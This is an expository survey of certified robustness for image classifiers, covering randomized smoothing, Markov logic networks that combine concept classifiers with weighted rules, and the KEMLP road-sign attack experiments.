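# Combining Neural Networks with Logical Rules to Improve Certified Robustness

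## Certified robustness and weighted logical rules

A certified classifier comes with a proof that no change to its input below a stated size can alter its answer. Such proofs matter because neural networks that do well on ordinary images often return a wrong label after a change too small for a person to notice. Most research on these proofs covers a single network, or a group of networks that all predict the same label. Since 2020, a smaller body of research has also used facts about how different labels relate. Researchers train several networks on related labels ("is a stop sign", "is an octagon"), connect their outputs with weighted logical rules, and prove a guarantee for the combined answer.

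Suppose an attacker wants a speed-limit sign to be classified as a stop sign. If a single network classifies the sign, the attacker only needs a small change to the image that flips that network's output, which is usually possible if the network is undefended. Now suppose the system also has an octagon detector, a detector for the word "STOP", and rules that a stop sign is an octagon and carries that word. Flipping only the first output would break the rules, because the other networks would detect neither the shape nor the word. The attacker must therefore fool all three networks with the same change to the image, so that their outputs satisfy the rules. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument with an image that one network labels "cat" and another labels "not an animal". *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues,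 2022) makes the same argument with examples that include pandas and fur.

The network that predicts the label the user wants is the main classifier. The networks for related labels are concept classifiers. A probabilistic model, the reasoning component, takes all their output probabilities together with the rules and returns corrected probabilities. (The papers usually say "sensor" where this text says "classifier".)

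So far, the argument suggests only that an attack is harder, not that it is impossible. Networks trained on the same images may share weaknesses, so a single perturbation might still fool all three. A proof of robustness needs a limit on how much an attacker can change each network's output and an exact description of how the outputs combine. The first certified systems use randomized smoothing to set the limit and a Markov logic network to combine the outputs.

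### What a certificate proves

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to an input x to make the classifier return a wrong label for x + δ. Yang and colleagues assume a strong attacker who has full knowledge of the networks and their parameters. The attack happens at test time, and its main restriction is the size of δ.

The papers here mostly measure the size of a change to the input by its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l2 norm of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift a thousand pixels by 8/255 each. The l0 norm counts how many entries of the input change, regardless of how much each one changes. It suits inputs such as lists of file features, and Zhang and colleagues use it for detecting malicious PDF files.

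Researchers can evaluate a defence by attacking it or by proving that no perturbation within a given limit will defeat it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found no harmful perturbation, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. A proof also covers perturbations that no known attack would find, but the methods that scale to large networks are conservative and sometimes fail to certify an input even though no harmful perturbation exists. For the same system and perturbation size, accuracy under attack is therefore an upper estimate of the true robust accuracy, and proved accuracy is a lower estimate.

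The certified radius of a prediction is the perturbation size below which the prediction provably stays the same. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and for which it proves that no perturbation up to size r changes the answer. The guarantee covers changes such as a sticker on a sign or a tilted camera only if the resulting change in pixel values is small enough in the chosen norm.

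### Randomized smoothing

The method of Cohen and colleagues builds a second classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and returns the label that f gave most often.

The guarantee comes from geometry. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud moved over by δ. When δ is short compared with σ the two clouds overlap almost entirely, so the share of copies that f labels "stop sign" cannot differ much between them, however erratic f may be. To make "not much" exact, write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse, which turns a probability back into a z. Suppose f gives label A to a share pA of the cloud around x. Among all conceivable classifiers with that share, the one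 that loses most when the cloud moves has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that worst case the share drops to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

If only two labels exist, A remains the majority label as long as this exceeds one half, that is, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more labels, let pB be the share of the runner-up. The certified radius is then

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is about 0.58. The derivation doesn't depend on the internal structure of f, so the method works for networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger l2 radius from pA and pB alone. A particular network may well be robust beyond that radius, but showing it would take more information about the network.

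Training still matters because a network trained only on clean images tends to misclassify noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on images with the same noise added. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, they certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, using the best σ for each radius. More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy. The classifier used at radius 0.5 was right on 67% of unperturbed images, compared with 44% for the one used at radius 3.0.

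Gaussian noise is used for the l2 norm, but smoothing can also use other noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) restates the method for arbitrary noise distributions, each with its own formula for the effect of a given shift.

In practice nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on pA that holds with probability 1 − α, with α = 0.001. They set pB to 1 − pA, and the procedure abstained if the bound on pA was one half or less. The proof is therefore statistical, so for any one input there is up to a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is wrong.

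Estimation also limits the radius that can be certified. If the true share of copies labelled A is p, all n sampled copies receive label A with probability pⁿ. Even when they all do, the highest lower bound on p that can be proved at confidence 1 − α is α^(1/n). This limit holds even for a classifier that returns A for every image. With α = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.99931 and the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies raise the bound to 0.999931 and the maximum radius to about 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ requires roughly 10⁵ copies, but that figure is rounded; their formula gives nearly 220,000. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the maximum radius is about 0.95, and certified accuracy is zero beyond it, however good the network is.

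### From a radius to a probability interval

A certified radius guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same for perturbations within that radius. The reasoning component takes probabilities as input, so it also needs lower and upper bounds on the octagon detector's output when an attacker can change the image by up to C.

The same mathematics applies when the network outputs probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes. Let g(x) now stand for the average, over the noise, of the probability that a network assigns to its label. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) each prove that Φ⁻¹(g(x)) can change by at most 1/σ for each unit of distance that x moves (in the first paper, σ is set to 1). The second paper treats a network that outputs 0.7 as one that votes "yes" at random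 with probability 0.7, so the earlier argument, which already covers random votes, still holds. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the same lemma to a network's internal features.

A perturbation of size at most C can therefore move Φ⁻¹(g) by at most C/σ in either direction. Turning this back into probabilities gives the form that Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, apply to each of their classifiers:

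Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − C/σ) ≤ output under attack ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + C/σ).

If g = 0.99 and σ = C = 0.25, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, subtracting C/σ = 1 leaves 1.33, and Φ(1.33) is about 0.91. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can therefore lower this output to about 0.91 at worst. The bounds are much looser for less confident outputs. Under the same attack, an output of 0.70 has an interval from 0.32 to 0.94, which provides almost no information.

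The interval and the radius give the same test for whether a two-way decision is safe, since the lower limit stays above 0.5 exactly when C is below σΦ⁻¹(g). Yang and colleagues therefore count an input towards certified accuracy when the proved lower limit for the true label exceeds 0.5. The interval is still useful when C is larger than this radius. Suppose a classifier gives the same answer on 100,000 noisy copies and the attacker's budget is 4σ, just above the largest radius that can be certified. The result can't certify that classifier alone, but the lower limit is still about 0.43, and a reasoning component that draws on other classifiers can raise it above 0.5.

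Each classifier's interval is estimated by sampling, so using more classifiers raises the chance that at least one interval is wrong. Yang and colleagues kept the failure probability of the whole system at 0.001 by requiring a smaller failure probability for each interval, about 0.00004 with 25 classifiers. This only slightly reduces the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify, from 3.8σ to 3.7σ.

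### Markov logic networks

In ordinary logic, a situation that breaks a rule is impossible. But real rules have exceptions, and networks under attack produce contradictions, from which ordinary logic allows any conclusion. In *Markov logic networks*, Richardson and Domingos (2006) attached a weight to each rule, so that a situation that breaks one becomes less probable rather than impossible.

The definition starts from truth assignments, also called possible worlds. For the two statements "this is a stop sign" and "this is an octagon" there are four: both true, both false, and the two mixed cases. Each rule i has a weight wᵢ. To score a world, add up the weights of the rules that are true in it and raise e to that sum. Dividing by the total of all the scores turns them into probabilities:

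P(world) = (1/Z) exp(sum of the weights of the rules true in that world).

Z, the total score of all the worlds, is called the partition function. (Richardson and Domingos write the formula for rules about many objects, so a rule counts once for each case in which it holds. For a single image, each rule either holds or fails.) The probability of one statement, say "stop sign", is the total score of the worlds in which it is true, divided by Z. Each added statement doubles the number of worlds, and calculating the probability exactly is intractable in general.

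Richardson and Domingos analyze a single implication with weight w. In road-sign terms, the rule is "stop sign implies octagon", and only a world with a stop sign that is not an octagon breaks it. That world scores 1 and the other three score eʷ each, so the normalizing constant Z is 3eʷ + 1. With w = 2, the three worlds that satisfy the rule have probability 0.32 each, and the one that breaks it has probability 0.04. Given a stop sign, the probability of an octagon is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 0.88 here. At w = 0 this probability is one half and the rule has no effect. As w grows without limit, the probability approaches 1 and the rule becomes absolute, as in ordinary logic.

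A weight is thus the log of a probability ratio. Other things equal, a world that satisfies the rule is eʷ times as probable as one that breaks it. Yang and colleagues' 2022 paper gives "dog implies animal" an illustrative weight of 10.5, so a world with a dog that is not an animal is about 36,000 times less probable than the same world with the rule satisfied. Their 2020 preprint instead writes the cat rule as a negative weight on the forbidden combination. The two forms give the same distribution because they differ only by a constant added to every world's sum, which cancels in the division by Z.

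The classifiers enter the same formula as very simple rules. A classifier with output p contributes the one-statement rule "my label is true", with weight log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Without other rules there are two worlds to compare. The one where the label is true scores p/(1 − p) and the one where it is false scores 1. Z is their sum, 1/(1 − p), and dividing gives

P(label is true) = [p/(1 − p)] / [1/(1 − p)] = p.

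With one classifier and no rules, the reasoning component returns the classifier's probability unchanged. With several classifiers and no rules, the scores multiply and each label keeps its own probability p. Any difference between the reasoning component's input and output therefore comes from the rules. Multiplying the scores also treats the classifiers as independent sources before the rules apply, even though one perturbation attacks them all.

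As an invented example, suppose an attacker has pushed the main classifier's probability of "stop sign" for the speed-limit sign to 0.90, while the octagon and text detectors both still give 0.05. Two rules, "stop sign implies octagon" and "stop sign implies the word STOP", each with weight 3, reduce the probability of a stop sign to 0.08. If the attacker also drives the octagon detector to 0.95, the probability rises to 0.45, and the attack still fails. The probability reaches 0.89, close to the main classifier's 0.90, only if the attacker drives both detectors to 0.95.

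To guarantee the final answer, the reasoning step must take the proved intervals as its inputs. In an example from the 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues, an attacker tries to hide a real stop sign. Smoothing bounds the main classifier's output between 0.3 and 1.0, which is not enough to certify anything. It bounds the outputs for the octagon and for the word "STOP" between 0.9 and 1.0. The rules are "stop sign implies octagon" and "the word STOP implies stop sign". After reasoning, the interval for "stop sign" runs from 0.7 to 1.0, and the system can certify the answer.

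The figures are plausible. If both rules are absolute, the corrected probability rises with each of the three inputs, so the worst case is all three at their lower limits, where the formula gives 0.79. This calculation assumes the worst value of every output, whether or not any single perturbation could produce them all, so it does not rely on the attacker finding it hard to fool several networks consistently. All of the gain comes from the text rule, which has the form "concept implies main label" (a permissive rule) and can only raise the main label's probability. With the octagon rule alone, the lower limit would be 0.28, slightly worse than with no rule, because a rule of the form "main label implies concept" (a preventive rule) can only lower that probability.

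## The kinds of knowledge that can be supplied

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes preventive rules, which state necessary conditions for the main label, from permissive rules, which state sufficient ones. For example, a stop sign must be octagonal, and the word STOP is enough to identify one.

### The effect of one rule on the odds

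Let p be the main classifier's probability of "stop sign", o the octagon detector's probability, and w the weight of the rule "stop sign implies octagon". Before the rule applies, the odds of a stop sign are p/(1 − p). The corrected odds are the total score of the worlds with a stop sign divided by the total score of the worlds without one. If we leave out a common factor that cancels, each detector contributes its probability to the score of a world where its label is true, and one minus that probability to the score of a world where it is false.

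The worlds without a stop sign all satisfy the rule, so together they score (1 − p)eʷ. Of the two worlds with a stop sign, only the one with an octagon satisfies it, so those two score p(o eʷ + 1 − o). Dividing gives

corrected odds = p/(1 − p) × [o + (1 − o)e⁻ʷ].

The factor in brackets never exceeds 1. It equals 1 when the detector gives the octagon a probability of 1, and falls to e⁻ʷ when that probability is 0. If the rule is absolute, the factor is o. In *COLEP*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) work through an example in which an attacker has disguised a speed-limit sign as a stop sign, with p = 0.9 and o = 0. Their corrected probability is 0.9/(0.1eʷ + 0.9), which agrees with the formula. A weight of 2.2 lowers it to one half, and a weight of 3 lowers it to 0.31.

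For the permissive rule "the word STOP implies stop sign", let t be the text detector's probability. Now the worlds with a stop sign all satisfy the rule, and a world without one satisfies it only if the word is missing too. The same division gives

corrected odds = p/(1 − p) ÷ [(1 − t) + t e⁻ʷ].

The divisor lies between e⁻ʷ and 1, so the odds can rise by a factor of at most eʷ and can't fall. An absolute rule divides the odds by 1 − t, so a text detector with t = 0.99 multiplies the odds of a stop sign by 100.

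The two kinds of rule therefore correct opposite errors. Preventive rules remove false positives, such as the disguised speed-limit sign. Permissive rules can recover a real stop sign that the attacker has hidden, which preventive rules can't do directly. If an attack has lowered the main classifier's stop-sign probability to 0.20 while the text detector still gives 0.95, a permissive rule of weight 3 raises the stop-sign probability to 0.72. When a label has several rules, each about a different concept, and no rules link those concepts, the rules' factors multiply.

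Each kind can also introduce its own error. A preventive rule rejects a real stop sign if the octagon detector misses the shape, and a permissive rule produces a false one if an attacker can make the text detector report the word. Gürel and colleagues describe each concept detector by two rates. For a permissive concept, the truth rate is how often the detector fires when the main label is true, and the false rate is how often it fires when the main label is false. For a preventive concept, the truth rate is how often the detector does not fire when the main label is false, and the false rate is how often it does not fire when the main label is true. A useful detector has a high truth rate and a low false rate on both clean and attacked images.

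### Hierarchies, exclusions and combinations

"Panda implies furry" and "dog implies animal" have the same logical form as the octagon rule. The fur rule describes an attribute and may have exceptions, while the dog rule describes a hierarchy of categories and holds by definition. Both are preventive when the narrower category is the main label. If the main label is "animal", the dog rule becomes permissive, and a confident dog detector makes "animal" more probable.

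A hierarchy can also supply rules in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues use rules such as "big cat implies lion or tiger", which are valid because their dataset has a fixed list of animals. Only a world with a big cat that is neither a lion nor a tiger breaks this rule. If the big-cat detector gives probability c and the classifier gives "tiger" probability b, adding up scores as before shows that the rule acts on "lion" like a permissive rule with t = c(1 − b), the probability of a big cat that is not a tiger. So a general detector can support a specific label only to the extent that the alternatives look unlikely.

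Several concepts can also determine a label together. For five-letter words, one rule in the paper is that D in the first position, A in the fourth and M in the fifth imply the word "dream". It acts as a permissive rule in which t is the product of the three letter probabilities, so three detectors at 0.90 each give t = 0.73. A rule that needs more evidence is therefore harder to trigger by mistake, but it gives less support when the detectors are unsure.

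Under an exclusion rule, two labels, such as "panda" and "dolphin", can't both be true. If the classifier assigns probability c to "dolphin", the rule multiplies the odds of "panda" by (1 − c) + c e⁻ʷ. This is the preventive factor again, with "not a dolphin" as the necessary condition.

An exclusion rule alone still allows a world in which the image shows neither animal. Zhang and colleagues also require the probabilities of all the labels from one classifier to sum to 1, so lowering one label's probability raises the others. For example, an attacked main classifier might give a stop sign 0.4 for "stop" and 0.6 for "yield". If each label implies its sign's shape with weight 3, and the shape detectors give 0.95 for the octagon and 0.05 for the triangle, "stop" keeps 95% of its score and "yield" keeps 10%. Rescaling the two scores to sum to 1 gives "stop" a probability of 0.87, even though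 both rules are preventive.

Without that rescaling, exclusion rules have the same limit as preventive ones, and they can never raise the probability of a main label that appears in no other kind of rule.

Arithmetic gives a different kind of consistency. Yang and colleagues extract four facts from news articles about a company: its share price on two consecutive days, whether the price rose or fell, and by what percentage. The direction must match the two prices, and so must the percentage. Suppose an article gives a fall of 4% from $50 to $48. If an attacker makes the network read the first price as $45, the prices now show a rise, which contradicts both of the other facts. Because any of the four values can be checked against the rest, these rules can lower a wrong reading and raise the correct one. (The appendix prints the percentage equation with its sign reversed, so that a rising price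 would go with a negative change.)

Researchers linked labels in this way before they used the method for robustness. In *Large-Scale Object Classification Using Label Relation Graphs*, Deng, Ding, Jia and colleagues (2014) built graphs of hierarchy and exclusion relations between categories and used them to improve classification on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues adopted both kinds of relation in their experiments on primates and road signs, but to improve certified robustness.

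### The rules built for each dataset

The table lists the rules that the two certified systems from 2022 used. Counts appear where the papers give them.

| Dataset | Main labels | Concepts | Rules | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2, animal photographs | 50 animals | 85 attributes, 28 animal groups | 1,562 animal-to-attribute, 28 group-to-member | Zhang and colleagues |
| PrimateNet, a subset of ImageNet | 18 primates | 7 primate groups | hierarchy and exclusion | Yang and colleagues |
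| Word50, images of words | 50 words | 26 letters in each of 5 positions | 250 word-to-letter, 800 letters-to-word | Zhang and colleagues |
| Word50, reduced | 10 words | two likeliest letters in each position | word-to-letter, exclusion between letters | Yang and colleagues |
| GTSRB, German road signs | 12 signs | 20 shapes and contents | 44 between signs and attributes, 14 hierarchy | Zhang and colleagues |
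| GTSRB | 12 signs | 13 shapes, colours and contents | sign-to-attribute, exclusion between attributes | Yang and colleagues |
| Contagio, PDF files | malicious, benign | 14 structural features | 28 between labels and features, 12 from the file tree | Zhang and colleagues |
| Stock news | prices on two days | direction and size of the change | 2 equations | Yang and colleagues |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 10 digits | 5 random groups | group membership, exclusion between digits | Yang and colleagues |
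| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 10 categories | 10 random groups | group membership, exclusion between categories | Yang and colleagues |

For the animals, the rules came from existing resources. AwA2 includes a table showing which of 85 attributes each animal has, and Zhang and colleagues made one rule from each attribute an animal has, about 31 per animal. To get the 28 groups, they followed each animal's name up to broader and broader terms in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

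With this many preventive rules, even the correct animal loses probability. If 31 detectors each give 0.90 and the rules are absolute, its odds fall to about 4% of their starting value. The system can still identify the correct animal because most others lose more, which is why the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 is so important.

A hierarchy alone can't separate animals in the same group. Yang and colleagues point out that if an attacker completely fools the gorilla classifier in PrimateNet, the rules may not distinguish gorillas from orangutans and chimpanzees, since all three are great apes. The yield and construction signs have the same problem because both are triangles.

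In Word50, each of the 50 words implies its five letters, which gives the 250 preventive rules. Zhang and colleagues found that any three letters in known positions are enough to identify a word in this list, so they added a permissive rule for every set of three, four or five positions, making 16 per word and 800 in all. The three-letter rules logically imply the rest, but the extra rules matter in a Markov logic network because every broken rule adds to the penalty. A world with all five letters of "dream" but not the word breaks 16 rules, compared with five if it has four of the letters and one if it has three.

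Yang and colleagues used ten words to keep the computation manageable. They kept only the two most likely letters in each position, which reduced the number of statements from 140 to 20 and left about a million possible worlds.

The two road-sign rule sets differ more than they appear to in the table. Zhang and colleagues treat an attribute as permissive if only one of the 12 signs has it, so an octagon implies a stop sign and the digits 20 imply a speed limit of 20. Twelve attributes are permissive. The other eight, such as "circle" and "symmetric", are shared, and each sign implies the ones it has. If each permissive attribute supplies one rule, 32 of the 44 rules are preventive. The rules they describe do not include the standard example, "stop sign implies octagon", because the octagon appears only in the permissive direction. The 14 hierarchy rules connect attributes to each other, such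 as "octagon implies polygon" and "digit 20 implies digit content".

Yang and colleagues list only rules that a sign implies its attributes and that attributes of the same type, such as octagon and triangle, exclude each other. As shown above, such rules can only lower a sign's probability, so the higher certified accuracy the paper reports for road signs seems to depend on something else. Yang and colleagues may also have assumed that exactly one sign is present, or used permissive rules like those of Gürel and colleagues, whose set-up they follow. The same question applies to their ten-word experiment.

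The PDF rules include 28 that have exceptions and 12 that always hold. A PDF file has a tree structure, and 3,514 yes-or-no features record which paths the tree contains. Zhang and colleagues picked by hand six paths that occur in most malicious files but not in most benign ones, such as a script that runs when the file opens, and eight paths with the opposite pattern. Each path gives two rules. For a malicious path, these are "malicious implies the path is present" and "benign implies it is absent". The resulting 28 rules have exceptions because the paths are only typical. The 12 tree rules always hold because a path can't exist without the paths above it.

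Yang and colleagues had no natural rules at hand for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they invented some. For the digits, they created five "pseudo attributes" and assigned each at random to four digits, so that every digit has exactly two. For CIFAR-10, they created ten and assigned each to between three and seven categories. A detector for such an attribute is trained to predict, for example, whether an image shows a 0, 3, 4 or 8. The rules add redundancy, as check digits do in an account number, but contain no knowledge about digits or photographs. This makes them a useful comparison for rules about fur and octagons.

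### Where rule weights come from

The simplest option is to set the weights by hand. Yang and colleagues treat them as settings to choose before the experiment, though they note that the weights could also be learned from data by maximum likelihood. In the ten-word experiment, they gave every word-to-letter rule a weight of 2 and made the exclusions absolute. A preventive rule of weight 2 leaves a word with at least 14% of its previous odds, so one misread letter doesn't rule the word out.

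Gürel and colleagues learn the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the ones that make the true labels of the training examples most probable given the detectors' outputs. In their system the detectors answer yes or no, so a permissive rule multiplies the odds by eʷ when its detector fires and has no effect otherwise. If the detectors make independent errors, as their analysis assumes, the best weight with plenty of data works out as

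w = log[α(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − α))],

where α is the truth rate and ε the false rate. A detector with rates of 0.90 and 0.02 receives a weight of 6.1. If an attack raises the false rate to 0.50, the right weight is only 2.2, so a system that learned its weights on clean images would trust this detector far too much. A learned weight also measures the detector as well as the rule: a rule without exceptions still gets a low weight if its detector is unreliable.

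When a system uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, the detector's confidence enters the calculation separately. Zhang and colleagues still learn the rule weights from data, by expectation maximization, alongside their approximate reasoning method. Kang and colleagues give each rule its own weight. They can also divide the rules into groups, compute a corrected probability from each group and average the results. Groups that predict the right label more often on the available data count for more in the average.

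### What each concept costs

Every concept needs labelled examples and a trained classifier. For most of the image datasets, these labels take little extra work because they follow from the main label. Once someone has recorded that foxes have tails, every fox photograph becomes a positive example for the tail detector, including photographs where the tail is out of the frame. Similarly, the letters follow from the word, and the shape follows from the type of sign. For PrimateNet, Yang and colleagues built the training set for each group by sampling images of its members.

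These concepts are therefore fixed groupings of the main labels, like the random groups for MNIST. They may be easier for a network to recognize, since octagons share a visible shape, unlike a random set of digits. Determining whether the rules or the extra training labels produce the gains requires a comparison between systems with the same labels.

The PDF features vary between files, but software can read them directly from each one. The stock experiment needed more work. Yang and colleagues took 4,810 articles about nine companies and labelled them automatically using known closing prices. In each article, they treated the dollar amount closest to the day's closing price as the correct one. They labelled the direction of the change by comparing the number of positive and negative words in the sentence. The networks are trained on these labels, some of which are probably wrong.

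Training and certification require more resources than labelling. For AwA2, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, for the main task and for each concept. At one network per concept, that makes 114 networks. Smoothing requires all of them to process every noisy copy of an image. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 copies for AwA2, so certifying one photograph takes about 1.1 million network evaluations.

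## Rules tested by attack without a guarantee

Attacking a system takes far less work than certifying it and gives a first idea of whether rules help. Gürel and colleagues took this approach in 2021 with KEMLP, their road-sign pipeline. A preprint by Yang, Zhao and colleagues had described a certified pipeline a year earlier, but KEMLP has no certificate. The evidence for it is a theorem about average accuracy and a large set of attack experiments.

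### How KEMLP combines its classifiers

KEMLP has 19 classifiers. The main classifier is a convolutional network that assigns a whole image to one of 12 German road signs. Each of the other 18 detects a type of border or a sign's content, such as digits or an arrow. Each sign has one preventive rule and one permissive rule. The preventive rules all concern the border, as in "a stop sign has an octagonal border". Six signs each have a border that is unique among the 12, so their permissive rules also use the border. The permissive rules for the other six signs use content, such as the digits 20.

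For those six signs with unique borders, a border detector is in effect a second classifier for the sign. It differs from the main classifier in the part of the image it receives. GrabCut, a segmentation program that contains no neural network, first separates the sign from its surroundings. The border detectors then receive only the border pixels, and the content detectors receive only the outlines of what is inside the border. Gürel and colleagues show examples in which these steps still extract the border and content correctly from images that fool the main classifier.

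They also trained each kind of detector to avoid its more harmful error, which is a false alarm for a permissive detector and a miss for a preventive one.

The reasoning component is a factor graph, a network in which each rule links the variables it mentions. The detectors' yes-or-no answers are fixed inputs and only the sign's label is unknown, so there are two worlds to compare and the partition function is easy to compute. For one sign, the calculation reduces to a weighted vote:

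score = b + w₀m + (weights of the permissive detectors that fire) − (weights of the preventive detectors that don't).

Here m is +1 if the main classifier predicts the sign and −1 if it doesn't, w₀ is the main classifier's weight, and b is a constant. The corrected probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose b = 0, w₀ = 2 and each rule has weight 3. Each of the two stop-sign rules has its own octagon detector. If the main classifier predicts a stop sign but neither detector detects an octagon, only the preventive rule lowers the score, so the score is 2 − 3 = −1 and the probability is 0.27.

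The main classifier is right on 99.38% of clean test images, so if the weights were learned by maximum likelihood from clean images alone, its answer would determine almost every prediction and the rules would have almost no effect. To raise the other weights, Gürel and colleagues randomly flipped the main classifier's answer in some of the training examples. Because they flipped only that classifier's answers, this method assumes that the detectors are as reliable under attack as on clean images.

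### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem is about weighted robust accuracy, which averages accuracy on clean and attacked inputs in proportion to how often each occurs. It covers a single yes-or-no label and assumes that the classifiers make errors independently given the true label and whether the input is clean or attacked, that the main classifier is wrong equally often on both labels, and that the weights are optimal.

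The simplest case shows how the gain grows with the number of detectors. It has n permissive and n preventive detectors, all with the same truth rate α and false rate ε, whether or not the input is attacked. Half of the inputs are attacked, and the main classifier is right on every clean input and wrong on every attacked one. Its answer therefore carries no information, so its best weight is zero and the detectors decide by majority. According to the paper, accuracy is then at least 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²).

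That exponent is too large by a factor of two, because the proof counts n independent votes when there are 2n. With α = 0.6, ε = 0.4 and n = 100, the majority is wrong about 0.2% of the time, while the printed formula allows only 0.03%. Counting all the votes gives

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²).

As long as α is greater than ε, the upper bound on the error still shrinks exponentially as detectors are added, so even weak detectors help if there are enough of them. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, seven detectors of each kind guarantee 95% accuracy, while with α = 0.6 and ε = 0.4, the same guarantee requires 75 of each.

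A second theorem gives a condition under which the pipeline beats the main classifier alone. Start with the main classifier's accuracy minus one half, add the truth rates of the detectors of one kind, subtract the false rates of the other kind, and divide by n + 1. Let γ be the smaller of the two values obtained by swapping the kinds. If A is the main classifier's weighted robust accuracy, the pipeline is more accurate whenever

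γ > √[(4/(n + 1)) log(1/(1 − A))]

holds for clean inputs and for attacked inputs separately. For the main classifier in the example above, A is 0.5. Detectors with rates of 0.9 and 0.2 then satisfy the condition only if there are at least eight of each kind, and even perfect detectors need five.

In the experiments, each sign has one rule of each kind. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so KEMLP can still improve on the main classifier, but the theorem doesn't predict the measured gains. (Kang, Gürel and colleagues later proved other results about when rules help, for COLEP.)

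An attacker would try to break the independence assumption by fooling the main classifier and the detectors with one perturbation, in which case adding more detectors may not help. All 18 detectors in KEMLP rely on GrabCut, so a change that disrupts its segmentation could make many of them fail at once. The theorem also describes average accuracy over an assumed population of attacked images, so it does not guarantee robustness to every perturbation of a given image.

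### What the road-sign attacks found

The test set had 3,888 images. Gürel and colleagues added KEMLP to seven versions of the main classifier: a standard one, four trained on images with adversarial pixel changes, and two trained on images with adversarial patches. They ran 46 tests, which covered stickers on stop signs, three natural corruptions, and 14 computed attacks in three settings each.

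In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the main classifier. In the two black-box settings, the attacker works from a substitute for the main classifier, trained either on the same data or to reproduce the labels that the whole pipeline gives. The table shows accuracy for the standard network, first alone and then with KEMLP. In the first two rows, the attacker can change each pixel only up to a limit, given on a scale of 0 to 255. The other rows show what the paper calls unforeseen attacks, in which the attacker computes a pattern of fog, snow or distortion to fool the network, at the stronger of the two levels tested.

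| Attack | White-box, main classifier | Black-box, copy of main classifier | Black-box, copy of pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes up to 8 | 43.13 → 71.76 | 67.98 → 79.53 | 60.52 → 76.18 |
| Pixel changes up to 32 | 3.63 → 26.13 | 25.69 → 41.85 | 24.28 → 37.50 |
| Fog | 34.18 → 62.83 | 59.93 → 68.54 | 49.13 → 60.65 |
| Snow | 24.54 → 53.22 | 45.34 → 57.77 | 36.45 → 52.16 |
| JPEG distortion | 27.01 → 63.40 | 65.90 → 74.90 | 51.98 → 67.64 |
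| Gabor noise (wavy texture) | 32.41 → 65.20 | 59.26 → 70.04 | 53.47 → 69.24 |
| Elastic warping | 24.31 → 52.37 | 57.64 → 66.69 | 54.53 → 67.80 |

KEMLP slightly lowered accuracy on clean images, from 99.38% to 98.28%. Against the stronger snow attack in the first black-box setting, it raised accuracy from 45.34% to 57.77%. On the test set, that is about 480 more attacked images classified correctly and about 43 more mistakes on clean ones. At these rates, KEMLP increases overall accuracy if more than about 8% of inputs are attacked.

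The gains are largest in the white-box column. This is to be expected, because a white-box attack is tailored to the main classifier and not to the detectors, so the rules have the most errors to correct.

KEMLP improved accuracy less under natural corruptions, except for contrast. Of 15 types, only fog, contrast and brightness lowered the standard network's accuracy by more than 10 points, so the paper reports only those. KEMLP raised accuracy from 76.23% to 78.14% in fog, from 57.61% to 72.43% under changed contrast, and from 85.52% to 89.58% under changed brightness.

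The sticker test shows the largest improvement but uses only 40 images of stop signs, with the stickers added digitally. The standard network classified two of them (5%) correctly without KEMLP and 35 (87.5%) with it. A network trained against patches reached 90% without rules, and KEMLP raised that to 100%.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, is the established alternative. Without KEMLP, a network trained on pixel changes of up to 8 reached 71.76% accuracy against white-box attacks of the same size, equal to the standard network with KEMLP. The adversarially trained network had lower accuracy on clean images, at 93.72%. But the comparison under attack favours KEMLP, because the attack targeted all of the adversarially trained system and only one of KEMLP's 19 classifiers.

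The two methods also work together. KEMLP raised the clean accuracy of the network trained on pixel changes of up to 32 from 74.74% to 91.46%. In a few tests, the rules slightly lowered accuracy. For example, the accuracy of a network trained on changes of up to 16 fell from 73.20% to 70.47% under black-box changes of up to 32.

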